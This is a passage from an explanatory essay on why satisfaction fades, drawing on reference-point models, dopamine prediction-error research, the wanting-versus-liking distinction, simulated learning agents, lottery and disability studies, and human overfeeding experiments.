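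These marks lag behind a trend, so rewards that keep rising land higher on the scale than they would if the marks had caught up. A steadily growing income should therefore keep pleasing people. In Rayo and Becker's model, by contrast, the reference point would include any predictable growth. Robson and Robalino cite airline pilots and intercity bus drivers, whose pay rises with years of service although their employers seem to have few training costs to recover. This is weak evidence that people like their income to grow, because employers may also use rising pay to discourage people from leaving.

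#### What the argument leaves open

These models show that fading satisfaction could be useful, but not that selection favoured it for that reason. Rayo and Becker mention another possibility, from the psychologist Shane Frederick and the economist George Loewenstein, that adaptation protects people from prolonged extreme emotion. The explanations make different predictions about a windfall that everyone knows will never recur. If adaptation is protective, the excitement should die down. Under the models' explanation, the windfall should not raise the person's standard for ordinary income, because it gives no information about future prospects.

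The models also don't explain why standards should rise more easily than they fall. They predict that a forager whose harvest drops from 50 to 10 will be miserable at first and then adjust. If people find it harder to get used to less than to more, the cause must be something outside these models.

### Why people don't see it coming

People often expect satisfaction to last longer than it does. Robson and Samuelson describe research by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, who asked students in Michigan and California how satisfied they were with their lives. The two groups gave similar answers, but the Michigan students predicted that Californians would be more satisfied.

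Foreseeing how the reference point will change could weaken the forager's incentive to choose well. Suppose the reference point is 10 today and will equal today's result tomorrow. Choosing the better hillside raises today's average happiness by 0.19. But choosing the worse one lowers tomorrow's reference point by 1 unit, which raises tomorrow's average happiness by the same amount. If the forager foresees this and values tomorrow's happiness at 90% of today's, the net advantage of the better hillside is only about 0.02, which may be too small to notice. Rayo and Becker point out that the problem disappears if the reference point depends on the forager's estimate of their luck instead of on the result, because choosing badly would then not lower it.

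Robson and Samuelson build this conflict into a model with two decisions, in which the first affects how well the person can do later. When the person makes the first decision, the happiness they anticipate has to reflect the whole future. Afterwards, a new standard that reflects the result guides the second decision better. Selection therefore favours people who don't anticipate that their standard will change. The model predicts that, on average, good outcomes please people less, and bad outcomes hurt them less, than they expected.

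In the model, people who misjudge their future happiness still make the choices that leave the most descendants. A student who moves to California for the sunshine may therefore make the choice that selection favours, even if the move doesn't make them as happy as they hoped.

### Learning from surprise

Rayo and Becker's forager already knows what each action tends to yield. An animal that doesn't know has to learn it, and the simplest way is to keep an expectation and correct it after each reward:

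new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − old expectation)

The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. If an animal expects nothing at first, always receives a reward of 10 for an action, and has a learning rate of one half, the error starts at 10 and halves each time.

| Trial | Expectation before | Reward | Prediction error | Expectation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
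| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 10 | 1.25 | 9.375 |

If pleasure follows the error, it fades even though the reward hasn't changed. By the tenth trial the error is about 0.02, while the expectation is 9.99, higher than it has ever been. An animal that can press one lever for 10 units or another for 6 will keep pressing the first. In the same way, an employee who feels nothing on payday still goes to work, and would be upset if the money didn't arrive. Satiation looks similar, but a full animal stops because food is temporarily worth less to it.

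Prediction errors alone also don't explain why people want more. An animal that has learned to expect 10 units of reward, and knows of nothing better, will keep doing what it was doing. To explain restlessness, the theory has to add something, such as a desire for pleasant surprises or a standard higher than what the animal already gets.

Most current models use a version of this rule that also counts the future:

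error = reward now + γ × value of the next situation − value of the present situation

Suppose a bell rings at unpredictable times and a reward of 10 follows shortly after. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the discount factor γ be 1, so later rewards count in full. Once the animal has learned the connection, the bell raises the expected value from 0 to 10, so the error at the bell is +10. The reward is then fully expected, so the error when it arrives is 0. If the reward doesn't come, the error is −10 at the time it was due.

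### Do dopamine neurons signal the error?

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the formula with Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys and found a close match. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

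*A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (Steinberg and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this activity causes learning. Rats usually learn little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the reward, because the reward is no surprise. When the researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons as the expected reward arrived, the rats did learn about the new signal.

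The same neurons also adjust their scale. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive coding of reward value by dopamine neurons*, found that the neurons' responses shifted with the amount of juice a monkey expected, and rose less steeply with the amount received when the possible amounts varied more. This is close to what Rayo and Becker's argument requires of a limited signal. Robson and Robalino describe another experiment, in which Stauffer, Lak and Schultz used two monkeys' choices between gambles to estimate how much each valued different amounts of juice. The resulting curves were S-shaped, as were, roughly, the neurons' responses to unexpected juice. Because the experiment used only two animals and a great many repetitions, it is better evidence about well-trained monkeys than about how values adjust in ordinary life.

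#### Recent challenges

Some dopamine signals seem to fit the theory badly. As rats run towards a reward, their dopamine rises gradually, which looks more like a measure of value than of prediction error. Kim and colleagues (2020) tested the two possibilities in *A Unified Framework for Dopamine Signals across Timescales* by suddenly moving mice forward along a virtual corridor. A value signal should have jumped and stayed high, but the dopamine signal spiked only briefly, as a prediction error signal should.

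Jeong and colleagues (2022) posed a more fundamental challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what might have caused it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. When they gave mice sugar at random times, the dopamine response grew with experience, although a standard prediction error should not grow as a reward becomes familiar. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, argue that dopamine controls how fast mice learn rather than signaling how wrong they were.

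Qian and colleagues (2025) defend the older theory in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice extra rewards that weakened the link between a signal and its reward. The dopamine response to the signal shrank when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when another signal preceded them. A prediction-error model could explain this if it properly represented the time between trials, but the model of Jeong and colleagues could not. The older theory is also harder to refute, however, because researchers can often make it fit the results by changing their assumptions about how an animal divides up its experience.

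The third view doesn't depend on how this debate ends. Animals clearly learn from surprises, whether dopamine carries the error signal or, as the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues, mainly produces wanting. But dopamine recordings can't show that pleasure fades as rewards become expected, because dopamine is not a direct measure of pleasure. To test whether pleasure fades, researchers have to ask people how they feel.

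### Asking people how happy they are

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) did this in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. Volunteers chose between certain amounts of money and gambles, and every few trials they rated how happy they felt. The researchers could predict the ratings from a simple formula:

happiness = baseline + a × recent certain rewards + b × recent expectations + c × recent prediction errors

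Each event affects happiness less as it recedes. If an event keeps 60% of its influence from one trial to the next, 8% remains after five trials. The total a person had won did not explain their happiness. The pattern held in a smartphone version with 18,420 players.

Suppose, with invented weights, that b is 0.5 and c is 1, and someone takes a gamble with an even chance of winning 10 or nothing. Their expectation of 5 adds 2.5 to their happiness. Winning then adds 5, leaving them 7.5 above the baseline, while losing subtracts 5, leaving them 2.5 below it. Low expectations make a win more surprising, but they also reduce the pleasure of looking forward to it.

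The formula therefore doesn't imply complete adaptation. A reward that arrives reliably causes no prediction error, but it still adds to happiness through the other terms as long as it keeps coming. The experiment lasted only minutes and involved small sums, so it can't show whether those terms would also shrink over months.

Blain and Rutledge (2020) looked more directly at the link with learning in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. Players could see how much each option would pay, but had to learn how likely it was to pay. Their happiness depended on how surprising each win or loss was, and little on the size of the prize. The surprise was useful for learning the odds. This supports the idea that momentary happiness tracks what people need to learn, at least in a game.

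### Agents that learn faster because they are dissatisfied

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to test whether habituation and comparison help an agent learn. The agents differed only in the reward they learned from:

learning reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the reward the task provides, such as food. Q is the value the agent has so far learned to expect from the action, so the second term represents habituation. The third term compares the reward with an aspiration level, ρ. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that earned the most task reward over an agent's life, and treated the learning reward as a rough measure of the agent's happiness.

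The agents moved around a grid with walls, poison and traps, and earned 1 point for each step they spent on the food square. One step in ten went in a random direction. In one version of the 7-by-7 grid, an agent that found the food could stay there. In another, it had to restart from a random square each time it found the food, and in a third the food moved every 1,250 steps.

| Average points over a lifetime | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Both |
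|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent restarts after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped in every case. Habituation alone made little difference unless the food moved, which is also when standards need to change, according to Rayo and Becker's argument.

#### How dissatisfaction helps

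A row of four squares, with food on the last, shows how comparison helps. An agent that learns only from the task reward gets 0 on each empty square, so it has no reason to prefer a new square to one it has visited, and it wanders. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 gets −0.95 on each empty square. The squares it has tried then look worse than untried ones, which still have a value of 0, so it soon reaches the food, where it gets 0.05 and stays.

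In an endless task, subtracting the same amount from every reward can't change which course of action is best. It changes only how the agent explores before finding that course.

Dissatisfaction also helps the agent leave when food disappears. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that learns only from the task reward eventually values the food square at 100, because it expects a point on every future step. The agent with an aspiration of 0.95 values it at 5, and the agent that also habituates values it at 1.04. If the food vanishes and the agents learn at a rate of 0.1, the first agent still values the empty square at 50 after nearly 700 steps of staying there. The second agent's estimate reaches zero after about 51 steps, and the third agent's after about 7.

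#### When it goes wrong

The aspiration level has to suit the environment. An agent with a very high aspiration eventually rates every square as bad and explores poorly. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a positive reward on an empty square, so it will probably never find the food. Agents with very low aspirations were the happiest by the researchers' measure, but earned little.

A more surprising failure appeared on a 13-by-13 grid, where food was harder to reach. To understand it, the researchers used a simpler version that always returned the agent to the start after it ate. Some agents that relied on comparison began to avoid the food, because eating returned them to the start, which they had come to value very negatively after many visits. One agent right beside the food took three steps to reach it instead of one. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through life raised the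 average score from 132 to 145. Habituation also helped, because when an agent expects the start to be very bad, an ordinary score of 0 is better than expected.

In a different task, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with random payoffs. When one option was clearly the best, comparison raised the average total from 4,384 to 4,649. When the options were nearly equal, comparison made almost no difference to earnings (4,786 against 4,792), but the agents that compared were much less happy. People faced with dozens of similar products may be in the same position. When payoffs kept changing, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration constantly. Agents that did this earned 34,609, against 32,220 for agents that made no comparisons, but they became ever more dissatisfied.

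These results show that dissatisfaction can help a simple learner, but other methods may help more. When one option was clearly the best, a standard algorithm that explores by adding a bonus for uncertain options, with no need for dissatisfaction, earned 4,876, more than the best agents with changing aspirations (4,796). The agents that learned only from the task reward had to find the food largely by chance, so they were a fairly weak comparison. The researchers also chose the best aspiration level for each environment, whereas a person would have to find a suitable one.

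### Lottery winners and people with disabilities

If people's standards adjust to their circumstances, lasting changes in their lives should affect their happiness only temporarily. *Hedonic Capital* notes that stories of such recoveries are common, and asks how people recover emotionally after becoming disabled and why a large lottery prize can add so little to well-being. The best-known evidence is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), in which Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

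This study doesn't show that everyone returns to the same level of happiness, though people often cite it as proof. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group, although their average was above the middle of the scale. The winners were not significantly happier, but a sample of 22 could easily miss a moderate effect. The researchers also interviewed people only after the event, so they couldn't measure how anyone's happiness had changed. The winners reported less pleasure from everyday activities such as talking with a friend, which is what we would expect if the win had raised their standards.

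Much larger studies have since found lasting effects. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) used surveys of Swedish lottery players taken 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less or nothing, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking over time. Because the draws were random, this is strong evidence that the money caused the difference.

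The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction. Defenders of the third view can reply that their theory concerns feelings, while people rating their life satisfaction also judge their circumstances. A winner may still think the money improved their life long after the excitement has faded. This reply is reasonable, but it means that surveys of life satisfaction can't count as evidence for the theory either.

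Disability is harder for the theory to explain, because two studies found that life satisfaction recovers only partly after it. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain from before they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, with larger falls for more severe disabilities, and then recovered little. In *Does happiness adapt?*, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) used the same British survey and estimated a larger recovery, with people regaining about half of the loss after a moderate disability and 30% after a severe one.

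Adaptation also varies between events. In the German data, satisfaction rose around the time people married and returned to about its earlier level within a few years. Widowed people took much longer to recover, and people who lost their jobs often stayed less satisfied even after finding new ones. A single mechanism that moved the reference point to match any lasting change would not produce such different results.

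The third view may still be right about part of well-being. Some feelings are useful only if they persist. Hunger has to last until an animal eats, and pain may need to last as long as an injury does. A disability can involve ongoing pain and new obstacles, which would keep causing bad surprises even in someone whose expectations had adjusted. To test this, researchers could compare disabilities that are equally severe on average but differ in how much they vary from day to day. If expectations drive adaptation, people whose condition is stable should regain more of their well-being.

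## Fourth view: wanting and liking come from different brain systems

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson think dopamine's chief role in reward is to make things attractive, whereas the third view treats it as mainly a teaching signal. In their account, dopamine gives this attraction, which they call incentive salience, to rewards and to the cues that go with them, such as the smell of a bakery. Pleasure depends on other, smaller parts of the brain. The attraction can therefore grow while the pleasure stays the same or fades, and an animal may keep pursuing something it no longer much enjoys.

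Incentive salience is narrower than what people usually mean by wanting. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, contrasts it with desires based on memory and planning. Someone who has decided to give up smoking has that kind of desire to stop, but may still feel the pull of a packet of cigarettes on the table. In what follows, "wanting" means this pull.

### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

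In the 1980s most researchers, including Berridge, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. To test this, they needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on whether an animal tried to get food. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats do much the same. In a taste-reactivity test, researchers run a liquid into a rat's mouth through a tube, film its face and count these reactions. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) used a millilitre of weak sugar solution over one minute, and counted tongue movements and paw licks as signs of liking.

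*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the brain areas that matter most for reward. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when a sweet liquid reached their mouths, they showed the normal signs of liking it. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then gaped at it, so their facial reactions could still change.

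When researchers stimulated rats' dopamine system with an electrode, the rats ate eagerly, but their faces showed no more liking. To increase liking, researchers had to inject opioids or certain other drugs into "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre. These injections doubled or tripled the signs of pleasure, while the same injections just outside a hotspot increased only wanting. Berridge suggests that intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires because intense pleasure requires several hotspots to act together. This is plausible, but it is inferred from how easily drugs produce each reaction in rats, not from how often people feel intense pleasure or desire.

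Results in people are broadly consistent with those in rats. Drugs that block dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted more of a food or drug, but not how much they said they liked it. People with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

### The salt lever

Wanting can also change before an animal experiences any new pleasure. In an experiment that Berridge describes, a metal lever came through a slot in the wall just before each rat received a mouthful of liquid three times as salty as seawater. The rats found the liquid disgusting and learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium overnight, which had never happened to them before. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and licked and nibbled it as if sugar would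 follow, even though they had not yet tasted the salt in their new state.

The simplest prediction-error model can't explain this, because in it the lever has a stored value that only a new and better outcome can raise. Berridge, building on the work of the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates, proposes that the brain recalculates a cue's pull from the cue and the body's current state.

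The rats' new need can't simply have multiplied the lever's stored value. If that value were −10, tripling it would give −30, and the rats would have fled faster. Their brains must have kept some record that the lever meant salt, and then valued salt according to their new need. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) had already applied a similar idea to other cues for salt, and to a sugar cue that becomes more attractive under amphetamine. Learning models that store outcomes as well as values could also explain the salt finding, so the result doesn't refute the third view as a whole.

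The result also doesn't show that wanting can last without pleasure. Sodium-depleted rats also like salt, so these rats would probably have enjoyed it if they had received it.

### How a cue restarts a meal

If researchers repeatedly present a cue while hungry rats eat, the cue can later make the rats eat when they are no longer hungry. A place where rats were hungry but had no food doesn't have this effect, so the cue seems to make food attractive rather than bring back hunger.

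A simple multiplication can show how this could happen. Suppose the pull of food equals the strength of the cue times the animal's hunger, and the animal eats whenever the pull is above 2. Hunger is 1 before a meal and 0.2 after it.

| Strength of cue | Pull before the meal | Pull after the meal | Does the animal eat again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | No |
| 15 | 15 | 3 | Yes |

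The meal cuts the pull of both cues by 80%, but the strong cue's remaining pull is still enough to restart eating. On this account, people can overeat even when satiety works normally, because satiety reduces wanting without eliminating it.

Wanting also comes in bursts. After researchers injected amphetamine into part of rats' reward system, dopamine stayed high for an hour. But the rats' efforts to get a reward surged when they heard a sound associated with it, then fell back within about a minute of the sound ending. Similarly, children in Walter Mischel's experiments found it harder to wait for a second marshmallow when they could see one.

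There is less evidence about cues and satiety in people. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* describes research that measured wanting by how quickly lean people chose between foods. Eating lowered their hunger but did not lower this measure in the same way. But fast choices might also reflect familiarity with a food. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* (2026) goes further, arguing that tasty food sometimes stimulates eating most strongly when people or animals are already full.

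### Addiction

People often need more of a drug over time to get the same effect, but some effects grow with repetition, which is called sensitisation. In vulnerable animals, repeated, spaced doses of cocaine or amphetamine make the dopamine system respond more strongly, an effect that can last for months or years after the last dose. Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that sensitisation increases only wanting, especially when a person meets a cue such as a syringe. If dopamine produced pleasure instead, sensitised people should enjoy their drugs more and perhaps need less of them.

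The older explanation is that addicted people take drugs to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that withdrawal from cocaine can be fairly mild. Their theory is meant to explain the minority of users who become addicted, which for heroin is 25 to 40% of those who try it.

They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The study fits the theory well, but it can't show whether stronger wanting caused the heavier drinking or resulted from it.

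Two stranger experiments show an extreme separation between wanting and liking. In one, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless, yet pressed the cocaine button more. In the other, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it painful shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. This is good evidence that wanting can occur without any liking, but we can learn little from such artificial stimulation about how often that happens in ordinary life.

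### Gambling and shopping on dopamine drugs

Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, 23.2% of patients reported binge eating, 15.1% compulsive shopping and 4.2% pathological gambling. Each was more common among patients taking agonists than among those who had never taken them. Estimates of how common these disorders are overall vary widely. A German guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* (2024), cites one study that found them in 14% of more than 3,000 patients, and another in which 46% of patients on agonists developed one within five years.

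The drugs, not the disease, seem to cause the compulsions. According to Berridge, the compulsions typically decline when patients reduce or stop the medication, and Robinson and Berridge report that unmedicated patients are less prone to addictions than other people. Gambling increases less than the most dramatic cases suggest, though. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* gives rates of 1.7 to 6.1% in Parkinson's disease and 0.9 to 2.5% in the general public.

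It is less certain that these patients want more without enjoying more. The best evidence comes from patients who take too much L-DOPA, another Parkinson's drug, which the brain converts into dopamine. They crave the drug more than other patients do but don't necessarily like it more, and the amount of dopamine it releases in them is related to how much they want it, not to how much they like it. The third view offers another explanation for the gambling. A drug that keeps stimulating the receptors might hide the dip in dopamine that follows a disappointment, so the gambler learns too little from losing. This explanation fits binge eating less well, because binge eating involves no obvious loss to learn from.

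Uncertainty may make gambling especially attractive. Rats are drawn more strongly to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that is always followed by a reward, even though the average reward is half as large.

### Why would selection separate them?

Some signal has to attract an animal to food before the animal can taste it. One suggestion is that wanting evolved first, as a pull towards a few inborn targets, and that pleasure and learning directed it later. But once an animal has eaten a food, a memory of the pleasure could supply the signal, so only its first approach to a new kind of food requires something else. There seems to be no direct evidence about which system evolved first.

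A separate system for wanting might also let an animal respond at once when its needs change. The salt experiment shows that rats can do this, and it should help wild animals such as deer, which run short of sodium. But liking for salt also rises at once in a depleted rat. A single system that recalculated the value of salt could produce both changes, so a need for speed doesn't explain why there are two systems.

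Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, gives a more precise reason. Digestion reveals a food's value so slowly that an animal would struggle to learn which action brought it the food. Pleasure provides an early estimate based on taste. If the brain withdraws this estimate once digestion has revealed the food's actual value, the estimate speeds up learning without changing what the animal finally learns. Dayan simulated three foods to show this.

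| Food | Reward from taste | Later withdrawal | Reward from digestion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sweet, no nutrition | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly sweet, fairly nutritious | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The very sweet food attracted the simulated animal quickly and then lost its appeal, while the most nutritious one slowly gained value and ended up with the most. Dayan knew of no one who had tried this experiment with real animals. His theory explains why pleasure and wanting might need different sources of information, but it predicts that wanting will end up matching a food's true worth. Something else, such as a drug that acts directly on dopamine, has to explain wanting that keeps growing.

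*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) sets out Edmund Rolls's theory, in which wanting and liking need not have evolved separately. Genes specify a goal, such as a sweet taste, and this makes the animal both work for the goal and feel good on reaching it. This explanation is simpler, but seeking and enjoying the same goal could still depend on separate circuits, as the results from the rats without dopamine suggest.

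None of these arguments shows that selection favoured wanting that outlasts pleasure. Such wanting may be a by-product. Alternatively, if the sight of food once meant a brief chance to eat, an animal that started eating again may have been better protected against shortage. Wanting would then be part of the mechanism behind the first view.

### Can anyone measure liking?

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that science can't determine whether animals feel anything. Berridge replies that we can't be certain about other people's feelings either. He also uses "liking" for a reaction that may or may not be conscious. This definition answers LeDoux's objection but weakens the conclusion, because rats without dopamine might react to sweetness without enjoying it.

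Measuring how rats drink gives a different answer from measuring their facial reactions. Rats drink in bursts, which get smaller when researchers dilute the sugar. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) reports that drugs that block dopamine also make the bursts smaller, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* defends the facial measure because licking is voluntary and so depends partly on wanting, whereas the taste-reactivity test puts the liquid straight into the mouth. That is reasonable, but if researchers discount every measure that dopamine affects, no experiment on rats could show that dopamine contributes to pleasure.

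Dopamine release also varies with how pleasant a taste is at the moment. In *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025), rats released less dopamine in response to sugar after it had been followed by sickness. This is consistent with Berridge's view that pleasant things often trigger dopamine, but dopamine doesn't cause the pleasure.

Others doubt that dopamine produces wanting. *Putting desire on a budget* describes experiments by John Salamone in which changing dopamine did not change which food animals preferred when neither took effort to get, but did affect how hard they would work for the better one. Dopamine may therefore control effort more than attraction. The amphetamine experiment counts against a simple version of this idea, because the rats worked harder only while the cue was present, not throughout the hour.

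Wanting and liking are hard to measure separately in people, because someone asked how much they want a food may answer by imagining how much they would like it. *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (2026) had people rate wanting and liking, first from pictures and then as they saw, smelled and tasted the food. At the picture stage, people with depression reported less wanting than others but no less liking. This shows that people can tell the two questions apart, but not that the answers come from different brain systems.

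In the brain imaging study *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026), activity in the nucleus accumbens, a main target of dopamine neurons, differed between food offers that people went on to accept and those they declined. An area at the front of the brain responded most clearly to whether juice arrived. The timing fits a division between wanting and liking, but the researchers didn't ask how pleasant the juice was, so the later signal may only have registered its arrival.

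### Is ordinary overeating like addiction?

Robinson and Berridge first applied their theory only to drugs, but now extend it to some people who binge eat. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that people prone to binge eating want sweet, fatty food more strongly. Most such studies measure people only once, so they can't show whether strong wanting led to weight gain or followed it. It is also unclear whether repeatedly eating rich food sensitises people as drugs do.

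Most overeating is milder than a binge. In the hospital trial, people ate more of the ultra-processed diet without rating it as more pleasant. More wanting without more liking would produce this result, but so would faster eating or denser food. Dayan doubts that clever combinations of sweetness and fat explain overeating, and cites experiments that separated the taste of food from its effects in the gut. The gut's response, which reaches the dopamine system through the vagus nerve, seemed to matter more than taste. People could therefore come to want a food more because of what happens after they swallow it, even if it tastes no better and nothing resembling addiction is involved.

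## Does the body resist gaining weight as it resists losing it?

If running short of food was the greater danger for human ancestors, nearly everyone's body should resist losing weight strongly and gaining it weakly. On the second view, if the limits on eating have decayed, people should differ widely in the point at which their bodies start to resist weight gain. If the limits are intact, people who gain weight in an experiment should lose it again on plain food. The theory that wanting and liking are separate predicts less about body fat, though it suggests that a drug could reduce the desire for food without spoiling its taste. The account of satisfaction as a learning signal makes no clear prediction here.

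### Making people gain weight

In the 1960s the physician Ethan Sims had inmates of the Vermont State Prison overeat for about ten weeks. Only a few gained weight easily, according to *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* (Lund, Lund and colleagues, 2020). *Endocrine and metabolic effects of experimental obesity in man* (Sims, Danforth and colleagues, 1973) reported that fattened volunteers needed more calories per unit of body surface to stay fat than they had needed to maintain their natural weight. This suggested that their bodies were burning off part of the surplus.

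Later experiments found little sign that the body resists gaining weight. The nine young men in *Metabolic response to experimental overfeeding in lean and overweight healthy volunteers* (1992) ate 50% more than they needed for 42 days and gained 7.6 kilograms. Each kilogram took 28.7 megajoules to store, close to the theoretical 26.0, so their bodies wasted little of the extra energy. *Physical activity and body-weight regulation* adds that neither these men nor the volunteers in another overfeeding study became more active to compensate.

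*The response to long-term overfeeding in identical twins* (1990) describes the best-known experiment, in which 12 pairs of young men ate an extra 1,000 calories a day on 84 days out of 100. They gained 8.1 kilograms on average, but one man gained only 4.3 and another 13.3. Gains varied about three times as much between pairs as within them, which suggests that genes influence how much weight people gain from overeating. The experiment can't show who would have stopped eating first, because the researchers fixed how much everyone ate.

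Bouchard and colleagues (1996) report in *Overfeeding in Identical Twins* that four months later, the twins had lost about 7 of the 8 kilograms they had gained. After five years, the twins they measured again weighed 5 kilograms more than before the experiment. They attribute this to normal growth and ageing, and the younger twins did gain about twice as much as the older ones.

The volunteers in *Long-term increase of fat mass after a four week intervention* returned less fully to their starting weight. They ate about 70% more than usual for four weeks, mostly fast food, while limiting their exercise, and gained 6.4 kilograms. A year later they were still 1.5 kilograms above their starting weight on average. After two and a half years they had gained more, while a comparison group's weight had not changed.

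In both experiments, people lost at least three-quarters of what they had gained, without anyone putting them on a diet. This suggests that the body has some defence against gaining weight, though that defence may not have removed the last kilogram or two.

#### Losing weight without eating less

People can lose weight after overeating even if their appetite doesn't fall. In *Imprecise control of energy intake*, 12 adults ate 35% more than usual for 13 days and gained 2.3 kilograms. When they could again choose how much to eat, they went straight back to their usual amount and still lost 1.3 kilograms over the next three weeks.

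Weight gain levels off partly because a heavier body burns more energy. Suppose each extra kilogram takes 25 calories a day to maintain. Someone who starts eating 250 calories a day more will gain about 10 kilograms and then stop, because maintaining the extra weight uses all the extra calories. If they go back to their old diet, they will gradually lose the 10 kilograms, even if their appetite never responded to their weight.

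Lund and colleagues note that people often gain about 10 kilograms during midlife, an error of about 0.2% in all the food they eat over those years. A person who ate by habit could be about as accurate, since a heavier body limits further weight gain. This weakens the popular argument that such a small error shows precise regulation.

Borer (2019), in *Understanding Human Physiological Limitations and Societal Pressures in Favor of Overeating*, goes further, arguing that people eat opportunistically, without regulating their energy at all. In her experiments, volunteers ate either a large or a small breakfast, and some of those who ate little received the missing calories through a vein. The size of the breakfast affected how full they felt, but the infusion did not. This is good evidence that people don't sense calories directly over a few hours, but it reveals little about what happens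 over months.

Appetite may respond only to a larger or longer surplus. Lund and colleagues cite one study in which people ate normally after three days of overfeeding, and another in which they ate much less after 21 days. The holiday gains that people tend to keep may be too small to provoke a response. They also occur mainly in people who are already overweight, so an average may hide people who hardly gain at all.

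### Pushing weight in both directions

Measured by energy use, the body resists gaining and losing weight about equally. In *Changes in energy expenditure resulting from altered body weight* (1995), Leibel, Rosenbaum and Hirsch had obese people and people who had never been obese gain or lose about 10% of their weight and then hold the new weight. Participants burned about 8 or 9 more calories a day for each kilogram of fat-free tissue after a gain, and about 6 to 8 fewer after a loss.

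Any large asymmetry must therefore lie in appetite. In *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?* (2016), Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues gave people a diabetes drug that makes them lose sugar in their urine, so they lost weight without trying to or knowing why. For each kilogram they lost, they ate about 100 more calories a day, which was more than three times the fall in their energy use.

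Nobody has measured the appetite response to weight gain as well as the response to weight loss. If the two were equally strong, the 12 adults who gained 2.3 kilograms should have eaten about 230 fewer calories a day afterwards. Their intake didn't fall significantly, but a drop of that size would be easy to miss in such a small group.

Stubbs, Horgan and colleagues (2023), in *Diet composition and energy intake in humans*, conclude from the evidence as a whole that the body responds much more strongly to a marked energy deficit than to a surplus. They acknowledge that the asymmetry may not be real, because modern food may push everyone's weight up.

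Suppose that appetite changes by 50 calories a day for each kilogram a person is above or below their natural weight, and that tempting food adds 200 calories a day whatever they weigh. Someone 4 kilograms above their natural weight feels no net pull, because the two effects cancel. Someone 4 kilograms below it feels a pull of 400 calories a day towards eating more. Their bodies resist gain and loss equally, but an observer would conclude that they resist only loss. Researchers could avoid this mistake by testing people on food that keeps their weight steady when they eat freely.

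### What happens to overfed animals

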